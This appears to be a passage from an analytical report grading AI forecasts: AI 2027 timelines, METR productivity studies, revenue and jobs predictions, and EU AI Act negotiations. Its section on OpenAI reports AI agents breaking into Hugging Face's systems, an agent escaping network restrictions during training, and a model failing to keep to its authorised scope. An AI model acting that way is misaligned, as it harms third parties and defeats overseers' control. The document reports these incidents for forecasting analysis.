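Naam reaches a less favourable conclusion from OpenAI's data on its agents' work inside the company. He finds that the length of real research task the agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than it does in AI 2027. The scenario's curve was based on METR's tasks, which are tidier than real research, so the original forecast didn't directly predict what Naam is testing. But the scenario depends on AI doing real research, and his test is closer to that than a benchmark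 score is.

None of these grades directly tests what the authors thought most likely, because their median dates were already later than the story's. They should therefore have expected a pace somewhat below 1.

### From too fast to too slow

The authors' forecasts moved later after publication, then earlier. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and The Independent reported that the group's revised model put superintelligence in 2034. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. By then, revenue was further ahead of the scenario than in the February grades, and company valuations had roughly caught up with the scenario.

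In August, the group added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, extrapolate uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast and that uplift minus 1 was doubling every five months, which would raise uplift from 2 to 3 in five months and to 5 in ten. The group's forecasts became only slightly earlier.

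The largest change came in November, after METR's report on Anthropic. The report's figures were a doubled pace of progress, with AI responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. From these, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast, consistent with 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7. They say this puts AI's effect on progress five months ahead of the scenario. On this measure, 24 months of the scenario took 19 months, about 1.26 times the scenario's pace.

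This can't replace the February average of 65%, because it covers only one measure. It also covers overall progress, while the uplift measure graded in February covered only software research. Overall progress also depends on growth in computing power, so if that growth stays at its usual rate, software research has to speed up by more than 1.7 times to make overall progress 1.7 times as fast. If software normally accounted for half of progress, software research would have to become 2.4 times as fast. The scenario had it becoming 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026.

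The two grades also imply an implausibly large change in nine months. In February, a pace of 0.17 meant that AI's effect on research matched the story's level less than two months after publication. By November, it supposedly matched the level at 24 months. AI may have sped up research a great deal in 2026, but much of the change in the grade probably came from better information about an effect that nobody outside the companies can observe directly.

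The November estimate is very uncertain. Applying the same calculation to METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.2 to 2.4. At the low end, the five-month lead would probably disappear. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic thought METR's report was "missing too much", and that Cotra, who works at METR, also wants far more and better concrete evidence.

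If the estimate is right, the authors' own model badly underestimated the speed-up, the opposite of their scenario's error. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 times in November. That forecast would have a squared error of at least 0.92. The authors suggest several explanations but reach no firm conclusion.

They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. thezvi worries that some people expect superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as a possibility. He also argues that forecasters should have changed their dates months before they did, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

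The next large test is at the end of 2026, when a central version of the scenario's original model predicts an 80% task horizon of about 120 hours, or three working weeks. METR's longest 80% horizon was just over three hours in May. Even if it has doubled every 3.6 months since then, it will be only about 14 hours at the end of December. METR has added longer tasks since May, so new measurements could be considerably higher, but a result near 14 hours would put the task horizon far behind the scenario, even if AI's effect on research is ahead of it.

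## Forecasts of revenue, work and public opinion

So far, people have forecast AI's social effects less accurately than its benchmark scores, but few of the social forecasts have come due, and their errors are not all in the same direction. Predictions about jobs are the hardest to grade, partly because economists disagree about whether AI has caused the changes they see.

### Revenue in 2025

The AI Digest survey's median forecast of $16 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half the actual $30.4 billion. Part of the problem was the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, because OpenAI's share of it dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the real total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also wrote that they expected revenue to grow two to three times a year, while it actually grew almost 4.8 times. The total error can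 be split between the starting figure and the growth rate:

30.4 ÷ 16 ≈ (6.4 ÷ 4.7) × (4.75 ÷ 3.4)

1.9 ≈ 1.36 × 1.40

The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure, while the actual result was about 4.75 times the correct starting figure. On this calculation, the errors in the starting figure and in the growth forecast were about equally large. Tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion, too low by a factor of 1.6.

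This split assumes that respondents treated $4.7 billion as an end-of-year figure. Someone who knew it was from August would have allowed for 16 months of growth instead of 12. At 2.5 times a year, $4.7 billion grows to $16 billion in 16 months. That respondent's error would have come entirely from expecting growth of 2.5 times instead of 4.75, not from the old figure.

Respondents were also too confident about revenue. They gave 111 usable 80% ranges, of which only 58% contained the result, compared with 70% to 87% on the five benchmarks.

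The choice of scale affects how much worse the revenue forecast looks than the benchmark forecasts. The median respondent predicted 57% of the rise in the best score on the cybersecurity benchmark Cybench and 44% of the rise in revenue, measured in dollars. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a quantity that grows by multiplying, the median respondent predicted 66% of the rise in revenue, so by that measure revenue was no harder to forecast than Cybench.

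### Public concern

The survey's question about public concern used Gallup's monthly poll on the country's most important problem. The median forecast was 2%, and the result was about 0.6%. A few respondents forecast more than 5% because they thought job losses and worries about AI safety would attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many others picked a round number.

The poll result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the revenue result. In a poll of 1,000 people, 0.6% is six people, so two or three answers can change the result a lot. The result also depends on the period, since Epoch AI's figure is an average, while Ajeya Cotra gives 1% for December 2025 alone. By her figure, the median forecast was twice the result instead of about three times. Respondents' 80% ranges contained the result 73% of the time, which is within the span of rates for the benchmarks.

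The poll also measures priorities more than concern, because someone who is very worried about AI may still name inflation instead. Cotra would prefer to track how high people rank AI among all issues, but she knows of no regular poll that measures this.

### Cotra's registered predictions

Cotra recorded her forecasts on 13 December 2024 and came third out of the survey's 421 respondents. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she overestimated benchmark progress and underestimated real-world usefulness, the reverse of the errors people are usually said to make. The main exception was FrontierMath, where OpenAI announced a much higher score about a week after her forecast.

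She expected revenue of about $17 billion. At first she thought she had misread the question as asking for total revenue during 2025, which was about $17 billion. She then realised that she must have multiplied the survey's starting figure by her expected growth, so the misreading hadn't affected her answer.

The outdated starting figure hurt her forecast more than it hurt the median one. Her forecast of $17 billion was about 3.8 times the $4.5 billion she remembers as the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $24 billion, which is too low by a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.8. She therefore predicted the companies' growth rate much better than her forecast suggests.

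Her forecasts for December 2026 come with ranges, which she gives as 20th and 80th percentiles:

| Quantity | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Combined annualised revenue of the three companies | $110 billion | $60–300 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 1–7% |
| Optimists about AI minus pessimists, in percentage points | +4 | −10 to +8 |

She describes her revenue forecast of $110 billion as roughly a fivefold increase, but it is 3.6 times the 2025 figure. A fivefold increase would be about $150 billion. A grader should use $110 billion, the figure she registered.

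### How much AI would speed up programmers

METR's trial of experienced software developers, in which tasks took 19% longer with AI tools, also tested forecasts, because the researchers collected predictions of its result. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how 16 developers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for five years on average. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The researchers described the design to outside experts and paid them more for accurate forecasts:

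| Forecaster | Predicted change in time taken | Error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 34 economists | −39% | 58 |
| 54 machine-learning experts | −38% | 57 |
| The developers, before starting | −24% | 43 |
| Baseline of no effect | 0% | 19 |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. All three groups' forecasts were less accurate than a forecast that AI would make no difference. The developers, who knew the projects best, came closest.

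The experts' answers were reasonable given the research available to them. Earlier experiments had found time savings of 21% and 56% on made-up programming tasks, and studies of real work had found increases in output of 14% to 51%. But made-up tasks are usually self-contained, while the projects in METR's trial averaged over a million lines of code and depended on unwritten knowledge. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

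The developers badly overestimated how much AI would help, but they could tell which tasks suited it. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time, and the slowdown was largest where they expected the least help. The trial provides only one outcome from a small group, so it can't show that experts usually overestimate AI's effect on work.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten developers from the first trial and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero (METR, 2026). METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may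 have made people less willing to work without AI.

The experts' prediction of nearly 40% may therefore have become true for some developers by early 2026, though METR's data aren't enough to tell. The prediction would still be wrong, because the question was about early-2025 tools.

### No agreed measure of productivity

Since the second trial, most evidence on AI's effect on technical work has come from surveys and estimates, and the results differ widely. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they produced with AI and how much faster they worked. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times the value, depending on how the question was worded, and 3 times the speed.

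Speed can rise more than value because people take on extra low-value tasks that AI makes easy. A large speedup in one part of a job also has a limited effect on the whole. If coding takes half of someone's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the job takes 0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10 = 55% as long, so the person is only about 1.8 times as productive.

The respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, during METR's first trial, and they forecast 2.5 times for March 2027. Asking the same people again in 2027 would show whether their new estimates matched their forecast, but not whether either was correct. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample is far from representative.

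Records of actual work have problems too. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on tasks they did with AI, and treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain. Epoch AI studied the main contributors to an OpenAI coding project and found that 8% of their working days in spring 2026 produced what would have taken an engineer more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. But AI judges estimated those hours, and the engineers might have chosen to build less without AI.

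Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive, though some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation assumes that the new code is as concise and as good as the old, but when developers in METR's first trial could use AI, they wrote 47% more code for the same expected amount of work and still took longer. Any grade given to the coding speed-ups in AI 2027 also depends on which measure is used.

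### Dated claims about jobs

In 2013 the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They were estimating what machines would be able to do, and didn't forecast how many employers would replace their workers. Many people read the estimate as a forecast of job losses, and on that reading it did badly, since the United States had more jobs ten years later. The longer deadline is still several years away.

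In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years, or possibly ten. Demand for radiologists was still strong well after the five years had passed. Hinton was thinking about reading scans, which is only part of a radiologist's job.

Employment can rise even if AI does part of a job much faster. The number of workers needed equals the amount of work demanded multiplied by the labour needed per unit. For example, if AI halves the labour needed per scan and hospitals order 50% more scans, they need 25% fewer radiologists. If cheaper scans lead them to order two and a half times as many as before, they need 25% more radiologists. Forecasting employment therefore requires forecasting demand as well as what AI can do.

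In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. These deadlines passed in September 2025 and March 2026. In February 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Code wrote about 4% of changes on the code-hosting site GitHub. That estimate excludes other AI tools and code pasted from chatbots, so the true AI share was higher, but it does not support a figure of 90% for the whole industry.

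The prediction was much more accurate for Anthropic. If its contributors each merged eight times as much code as before and still wrote the same amount by hand, AI wrote seven-eighths of the merged code, or about 88%. But that figure is for spring 2026, more than six months after the first deadline. Amodei didn't say whose code he meant, so graders could call the prediction either late but nearly right or simply wrong, depending on how strict they are.

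In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. The five years end in May 2030, but "could" makes the warning hard to disprove even then. The effects on employment have been much smaller so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no sign of widespread job losses from AI in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, compared with about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI.

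### Young workers: AI or remote work?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did find a large difference among workers aged 22 to 25. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11% in the two-fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the others. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. The fall came mostly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than letting more of them go.

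The gap was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. An earlier version of the research, which adjusted for changes at individual firms, gave 13% for that date, so comparing 13% with 19% exaggerates the increase. If the gap kept growing by 4 points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be a very large change, but less than Amodei's figure of half, even if AI caused all of it.

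Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they account for the education that occupations require, and some differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in their payroll data than in national surveys. But young workers lost ground mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to assist with their work.

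Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, argue that remote work explains more of the fall in junior hiring than AI does. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, so experienced applicants become more attractive. The two effects are easy to confuse because jobs that people can do from home also tend to be the most exposed to AI (rank correlation 0.77).

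Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia to separate the effects of AI and remote work. When they analysed each factor alone, high exposure to either predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero.

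The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming points out that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. Even in September 2023, only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI, according to Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment*. A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), found lower earnings among new workers in jobs suited to remote work but no consistent harm in jobs exposed to AI.

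Others blame wider economic conditions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that unemployment has also risen among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in AI-exposed jobs. This suggests that something besides AI has weakened the market for young workers, though it doesn't explain the gap between occupations. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. That explanation has become less convincing because the gap kept widening long after rates peaked.

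AI can't have started the decline, but it may be worsening it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persisted when they accounted for remote work. Their data count young people in work and run to June 2026, while Lambert and Schindler's measure the junior share of new hires and end in 2025. Deming's explanation could account for the early fall, and AI for some of the gap's later widening. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that remote work split junior jobs into routine tasks that software could then take over.

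Future data could help separate these explanations. If remote work is the main cause and stays at a stable level, the gap should stop growing. If AI is the main cause, the gap should keep growing as firms use more of it, especially where it automates tasks.

### Short records, slow adoption and employers' choices

Epoch AI suggests that survey respondents did worse on real-world effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Under Farmer and Lafond's error formula for technology costs, a forecast based on one past yearly change has a typical error about 1.4 times as large as one based on 16 when forecasting one year ahead, and more than twice as large when forecasting five years ahead. AI companies had only a few years of substantial revenue when the survey began. The calculation also assumes a constant underlying growth rate, but the rate changed.

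Slow adoption by firms can delay effects on employment without delaying revenue. A company can pay for AI tools as soon as it decides to try them, but may need years to reorganise its work around them. This may be why forecasters underestimated revenue in 2025, while predictions of large effects on jobs have so far not come true.

The delay is much shorter where buyers can change suppliers easily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of an online freelance platform, which found that writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Other research found that demand for freelance machine-learning programming rose by 24%. National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear relation between AI and total employment. A forecast for jobs in general can therefore miss large changes that affect small groups in opposite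 directions.

Employers' decisions add uncertainty that better data on AI wouldn't remove. A firm that expects AI to improve may stop hiring juniors before the tools can do their work, while another may keep hiring them because it will need experienced staff later. Lambert and Schindler think firms could learn to train beginners remotely, which would help young workers even if AI stayed the same.

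Regulators can have as large an effect. Suppose there is an 80% chance that software will read scans better than radiologists by some date, and a 25% chance that regulators will then let it work without a doctor's approval. The chance that hospitals can legally use it that way is 20%, and some may still prefer to keep a doctor involved.

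## Forecasting what AI companies and governments will decide

A single decision can settle a forecasting question in a day, whatever the trend was. Few dated forecasts of decisions about AI have come due, but the results so far suggest that new government action is especially hard to predict a year ahead. When the EU postponed part of its AI law in 2026, anyone who had read the lawmakers' positions could name the new dates six weeks before the deal, but it was much harder to tell whether the deal would come in time.

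### Reasons to hide a result and reasons to publish it

Some respondents to the AI Digest survey for 2025 tried to predict which test results companies would publish. They expected companies to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, because a high score would suggest that a model was good at attacking computer systems and would bring its developer more scrutiny. The median forecast for the Cybench score was 20 points too low. Epoch AI suggests that this reasoning was one of two main causes of the error, though that is a guess based on the few dozen respondents who explained their forecasts.

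The same belief may have contributed a little to respondents' forecast of a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk. It can't have been the main cause, because OpenAI had the same reason to play down cybersecurity and model autonomy risks, and the median respondent correctly expected both ratings to rise.

Developers have an incentive to avoid scrutiny, but they may also want to sell their model to security teams, match a rival that has published its own score, or show that they test for dangerous abilities. A company that rates a risk too low also looks careless if someone later demonstrates the danger. A forecaster who considers only one of these incentives can predict the wrong decision, even if that incentive is real.

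The argument was weaker still because the question was about the best score, and only one company had to report it. Suppose five companies could each reach a high score and each has a 60% chance of keeping it quiet. If they decide independently, the chance that all five stay silent is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If they all respond to the same pressure in the same way, the chance is closer to 60%. The forecaster has to judge how similar the companies are as well as what a typical one wants.

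Reasoning from incentives also contributed to the opposite error, an overestimate of scores on SWE-Bench Verified. Companies probably did train hard for that test, as some respondents expected, but their incentive to score well didn't guarantee that they would.

### The State of AI Report's 69 predictions

The *State of AI Report* has published predictions for the next twelve months every year since 2018. The scorecard in its *AI predictions for 2027* lists 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded predictions. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partial hits.

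In an analysis of the first 59 grades, the State of AI Report claims to have predicted technical progress and how AI developers would behave more accurately than what investors and governments would decide. Its scores by topic only partly support this. Predictions about geopolitics and investment scored 38% each, with four predictions in each topic, but those about policy scored 67%, slightly above research at 63%.

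The topic labels don't separate technology from decisions very well. For example, the report files a Chinese laboratory's research breakthrough under geopolitics, and the failure of Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm under hardware. Sorting all 69 by what mainly settled them gives a clearer comparison, though several could go in more than one row:

| What settled the prediction | Hits | Partial hits | Misses | Score with half credit |
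|---|---|---|---|---|
| A technical result | 12 | 3 | 5 | 68% |
| A choice by companies, investors or other organisations | 13 | 3 | 8 | 60% |
| Users, audiences, markets or voters | 5 | 2 | 6 | 46% |
| A decision by governments, regulators or courts | 3 | 5 | 4 | 46% |

When sorted this way, predictions about technology did best and predictions about official decisions did worst, with company decisions closer to technology. The samples are small, so even the gap in full hits between technical results (12 of 20) and official decisions (3 of 12) would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

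Generous grading also raised the score for technical predictions. One was that a small image-recognition model would match the best accuracy of the time, 90.88%, with a tenth of the parameters. The report counted this as a hit because a model reached 89.53% with about a fifth of the parameters. It also counted as a hit the prediction that AI agents of a certain design would surpass people in rich game environments, because two systems "make progress in this direction". If both were misses, the technical score would fall to 58%, slightly below the score for company decisions.

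Two of the three correct predictions about official decisions were that something would not happen. One said that global AI governance wouldn't get far beyond voluntary commitments, and the other that Nvidia wouldn't complete its purchase of Arm. Nvidia and the seller abandoned that deal in February 2022, citing regulatory challenges, according to the State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right*. The other ten predictions were that something new would happen, and only one fully came true, when American and British regulators began examining Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI.

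The report rejects that baseline because the predictions are deliberately about unlikely events, and predicting that nothing unusual will happen "would score well and say nothing". This is a fair defence of the predictions' usefulness, but without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether one correct prediction in ten shows skill.

Many of the failed forecasts were wrong mainly about timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would, within a year, become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario placed the clash over chips two years too late.

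Predictions about decisions can also include a motive that the grading doesn't test. In 2025 the report predicted that a major AI lab would return to releasing open models "to win over the current US administration". The prediction was graded a hit because Nvidia and others had released open models and companies had supported an American open-model policy, but this evidence doesn't show why the companies released the models.

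### Reconstructing the EU's postponement

The 2024 *State of AI Report* also predicted that the EU would apply its AI Act more softly than people expected because lawmakers would worry that they had gone too far. The prediction was scored as only a partial hit in 2025, but the EU postponed some of the Act's most important duties in 2026.

The Act imposes special duties on "high-risk" AI, such as systems used in hiring, education or policing. The duties for stand-alone systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. The Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament both had to approve the delay.

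Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament, describes the main positions in March 2026:

- The Commission wanted the duties to start six months after it confirmed that the standards were available, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest.
- The Council, from 13 March, wanted a fixed date of 2 December 2027.
- The Parliament's committees backed the same fixed date on 18 March.
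- CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, also wanted 2 December 2027.
- The telecoms groups Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards were in place.
- Consumer and digital rights groups objected to the delay, and many wanted the Act left alone.

The full Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. EDRi, a digital rights network, argued in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the Commission should have supported the existing law with guidance, resources and enforcement capacity instead of reopening it.

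These positions are enough to calculate a weighted mean, with each actor weighted by its clout times its salience. The calculation is a reconstruction made after the outcome was known, and the clout and salience figures are rough judgements. The Council and Parliament get the most clout because the law needed approval from both.

On the scale, 0 means keeping the original date and 100 means the delay the telecoms groups wanted, which was a year from the arrival of the standards. Calculating that delay requires an assumption about when the standards would arrive. If they had arrived in June 2027, the last moment at which the Commission's six-month rule would still have mattered, the year would have ended in June 2028, a delay of 22 months. A delay of 16 months, to December 2027, therefore scores 73.

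| Actor | Position | Clout | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | 73 | 60 | 80 | 4,800 |
| Council | 73 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| Parliament | 73 | 100 | 80 | 8,000 |
| CCIA Europe | 73 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Telecoms groups | 100 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| Consumer and rights groups | 0 | 10 | 90 | 900 |

The weighted mean is 71, which corresponds to a delay of 15.6 months, or late November 2027. The final law set the date at 2 December 2027, so the error is less than two points. For AI built into products such as machinery, the Council and Parliament also agreed in advance on 2 August 2028, which the law adopted.

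The model added very little here, because the two bodies that had to agree already wanted the same date. A forecaster who predicted that date would have been exactly right. The weighted mean was slightly off because it gave some influence to groups that had no vote. Even an unweighted average of the six positions, 65, would have been only about seven weeks too early.

### Two points on which the lawmakers disagreed

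A better test from the same negotiations was the dispute over when companies must start marking AI-generated content in a form that computers can read. The Act requires this from 2 August 2026. The Commission and Council wanted to give systems already on the market six extra months, the Parliament's committees wanted three, and CCIA Europe asked for twelve. In the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), a collection of member states' comments, Poland opposed any delay and called this its "first priority" and a red line.

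The law gave companies four extra months, until 2 December 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* reports. The table compares simple forecasts of that result, using the same weights as before and counting Poland as part of the Council:

| Forecast | Extra time | Error |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the original law | None | 4 months |
| The Commission's proposal passes unchanged | 6 months | 2 months |
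| Weighted mean position | 5.1 months | 1.1 months |
| Halfway between Council and Parliament | 4.5 months | 0.5 months |

Knowing the actors' positions clearly helped on this issue, but including more actors and weighting them didn't. This fits the larger tests on EU legislation, where simple averages were hard to beat. But this is only one outcome, and it could easily have been five months.

The hardest dispute was over AI in products that already had their own safety laws, including machinery, medical devices and toys. The Parliament wanted those laws to cover the AI, and the Council resisted. The deal made that change only for machinery. On a scale from 0 (no products moved to their own laws) to 100 (all moved), giving the two sides equal weight produces a forecast of 50. The actual result was 25 or less if the product groups count equally, because machinery was one of at least four.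 The deal also narrowed the definition of a safety component, which freed some other products from high-risk duties, but this scale doesn't measure that change.

### Whether the deal would come in time

The weighted mean did not indicate whether the delay would become law before the original duties applied on 2 August. Finland had warned in February that adding new bans to the package would push its adoption closer to that deadline. The lawmakers still added a ban on AI that creates sexual images of people without their consent.

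The law firm behind A&O Shearman's *Digital omnibus on AI* expected a political agreement by 28 April and possible publication of the law in July. Negotiators talked for about 12 hours on 28 April and failed, because of the dispute over products. The next day, a company that sells AI compliance software published probabilities for what would follow in Modulos' *Is the EU AI Act Delayed?* (2026):

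- 30% for an agreement at the next meeting, around 13 May
- 25% for a late agreement in the summer, after the original deadline had passed
- 15% for a deal on everything except the dispute over products
- 30% for no deal before 2 August.

Negotiators reached an agreement on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, up from 23 in March, and the Council gave final approval on 29 June. The National Law Review reported that the changes entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

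Adding the 30% and the 15% gives a 45% chance that the delay would be law in time, assuming that a partial deal would also have passed before August. The squared error is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored. Modulos described the eventual compromise well in its 30% scenario, which had some product groups moving and others staying. It has a commercial interest in telling companies not to rely on a delay, though one forecast can't show whether that affected its numbers.

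A trend-style baseline would have done worse. According to Modulos, earlier parts of the Act had started to apply on schedule in February and August 2025. With two deadlines out of two kept, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 75% chance that the next one would hold, for a squared error of 0.56. This would have been a strange forecast by April 2026, since both the Council and the Parliament had already voted for a delay, but the baseline uses only the record of past deadlines.

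The published positions showed what the lawmakers would agree on, and a probability could express the doubt about when they would agree. Forecasting both required knowing about the unresolved dispute over products, a small part of the package that nearly delayed all of it.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

The EU's lawmakers largely kept to their published positions, but a company can change its position on its own. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety measures for increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that a new version had dropped the pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

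An actor-based forecaster who had treated the old pledge as Anthropic's fixed position would have overestimated the chance of a pause. How much Anthropic would lose by keeping the pledge depended on what rivals were doing. Suppose it values the safety benefit of a pause at 5 units, and the loss of ground to rivals at 3 units if its lead is long and 8 if its lead is short. It would pause with the long lead but not with the short one, though it cares equally about safety in both cases. AI 2027 estimated the lead among the top American companies at two months or less, so the new condition may seldom apply.

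Companies had been competing for years while the pledge stood, so competition couldn't have told forecasters when the change would come, even if it makes the change look predictable in hindsight. A fair test needs a forecast published before the change, and the *State of AI Report*'s ten predictions from 2025 don't include one about safety pledges. The closest prediction on its scorecard is from 2019, when it predicted that within a year at least one major AI company would substantially change how it governed itself. The report graded that a miss, with the comment "business as usual".

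### OpenAI's pauses and the shelved release

OpenAI's decisions in August and September 2026 were even harder to predict from what it had wanted earlier in the year, because they followed incidents. In July its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Axios reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

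In September an agent escaped network restrictions during a training run. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI then said it would pause all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that let them operate tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

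An invented example shows how an incident can change an actor-based forecast. On this scale, 0 means releasing a model on schedule and 100 means stopping work on it:

| Group in the company | Clout | Position before | Salience before | Position after | Salience after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales staff | 40 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Safety staff | 20 | 100 | 80 | 100 | 80 |
| Senior leaders | 100 | 20 | 50 | 80 | 90 |

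The weighted mean rises from 27 before the incident to 64 afterwards. If the leaders had given the issue more attention but kept their position at 20, the mean would have fallen slightly, to 25. Nearly all the effect comes from the leaders changing their minds. In the more complex bargaining models, actors move because other actors put pressure on them, so these models cannot represent an event that changes what an actor wants.

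To forecast such a pause in advance, someone would have needed the chance of a serious incident as well as the company's likely response:

P(pause) = P(incident) × P(pause after an incident) + P(no incident) × P(pause without one)

If an incident has a 10% chance of happening, and the company has a 70% chance of pausing after one and a 2% chance otherwise, the overall chance of a pause is about 9%. A forecaster who understood the company perfectly could therefore have given the pause a low probability without making a mistake. That understanding would still have been useful, because the forecaster would have known to raise the forecast to 70% as soon as an incident happened.

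Neither the AI Digest survey for 2025 nor the *State of AI Report*'s predictions from that year covered whether a leading company would halt training. AI 2027's slowdown ending can't count as a successful forecast of OpenAI's pauses, because the paper didn't assign that ending a probability.

The shelved release also shows the risk of relying on a company's own plans. A planned date is often good evidence, since the company knows its products and controls the launch, but the company can cancel for reasons outsiders learn only later.

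### How decisions break a trend

A pause in training delays a capability, whereas withholding a finished model leaves the company with the capability but keeps the model off any trend chart that includes only public models.

Short pauses hardly show up in a fast trend. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a two-week pause leaves a company's horizon about 8% lower than it would otherwise have been. The uncertainty in METR's estimate of a single model's horizon is many times larger than that, so nobody could detect such a pause from METR's chart.

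Holding back models for longer has a much larger effect on the public record. If a company kept improving its models but released nothing for six months, its best internal model would have a horizon about 2^(6 ÷ 3.6) ≈ 3.2 times as long as its best public one. A forecaster with only public data would see a slowdown, followed by an apparent jump when releases resumed.

The gap can also bias the trend downward. If companies are most likely to hold back the models with the most dangerous abilities, the models they release will understate what the most advanced models can do. Forecasters can reduce this problem by recording when a company finished training a model as well as when it released it, but only if the company discloses when training finished.

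### Forecasts that change what they predict

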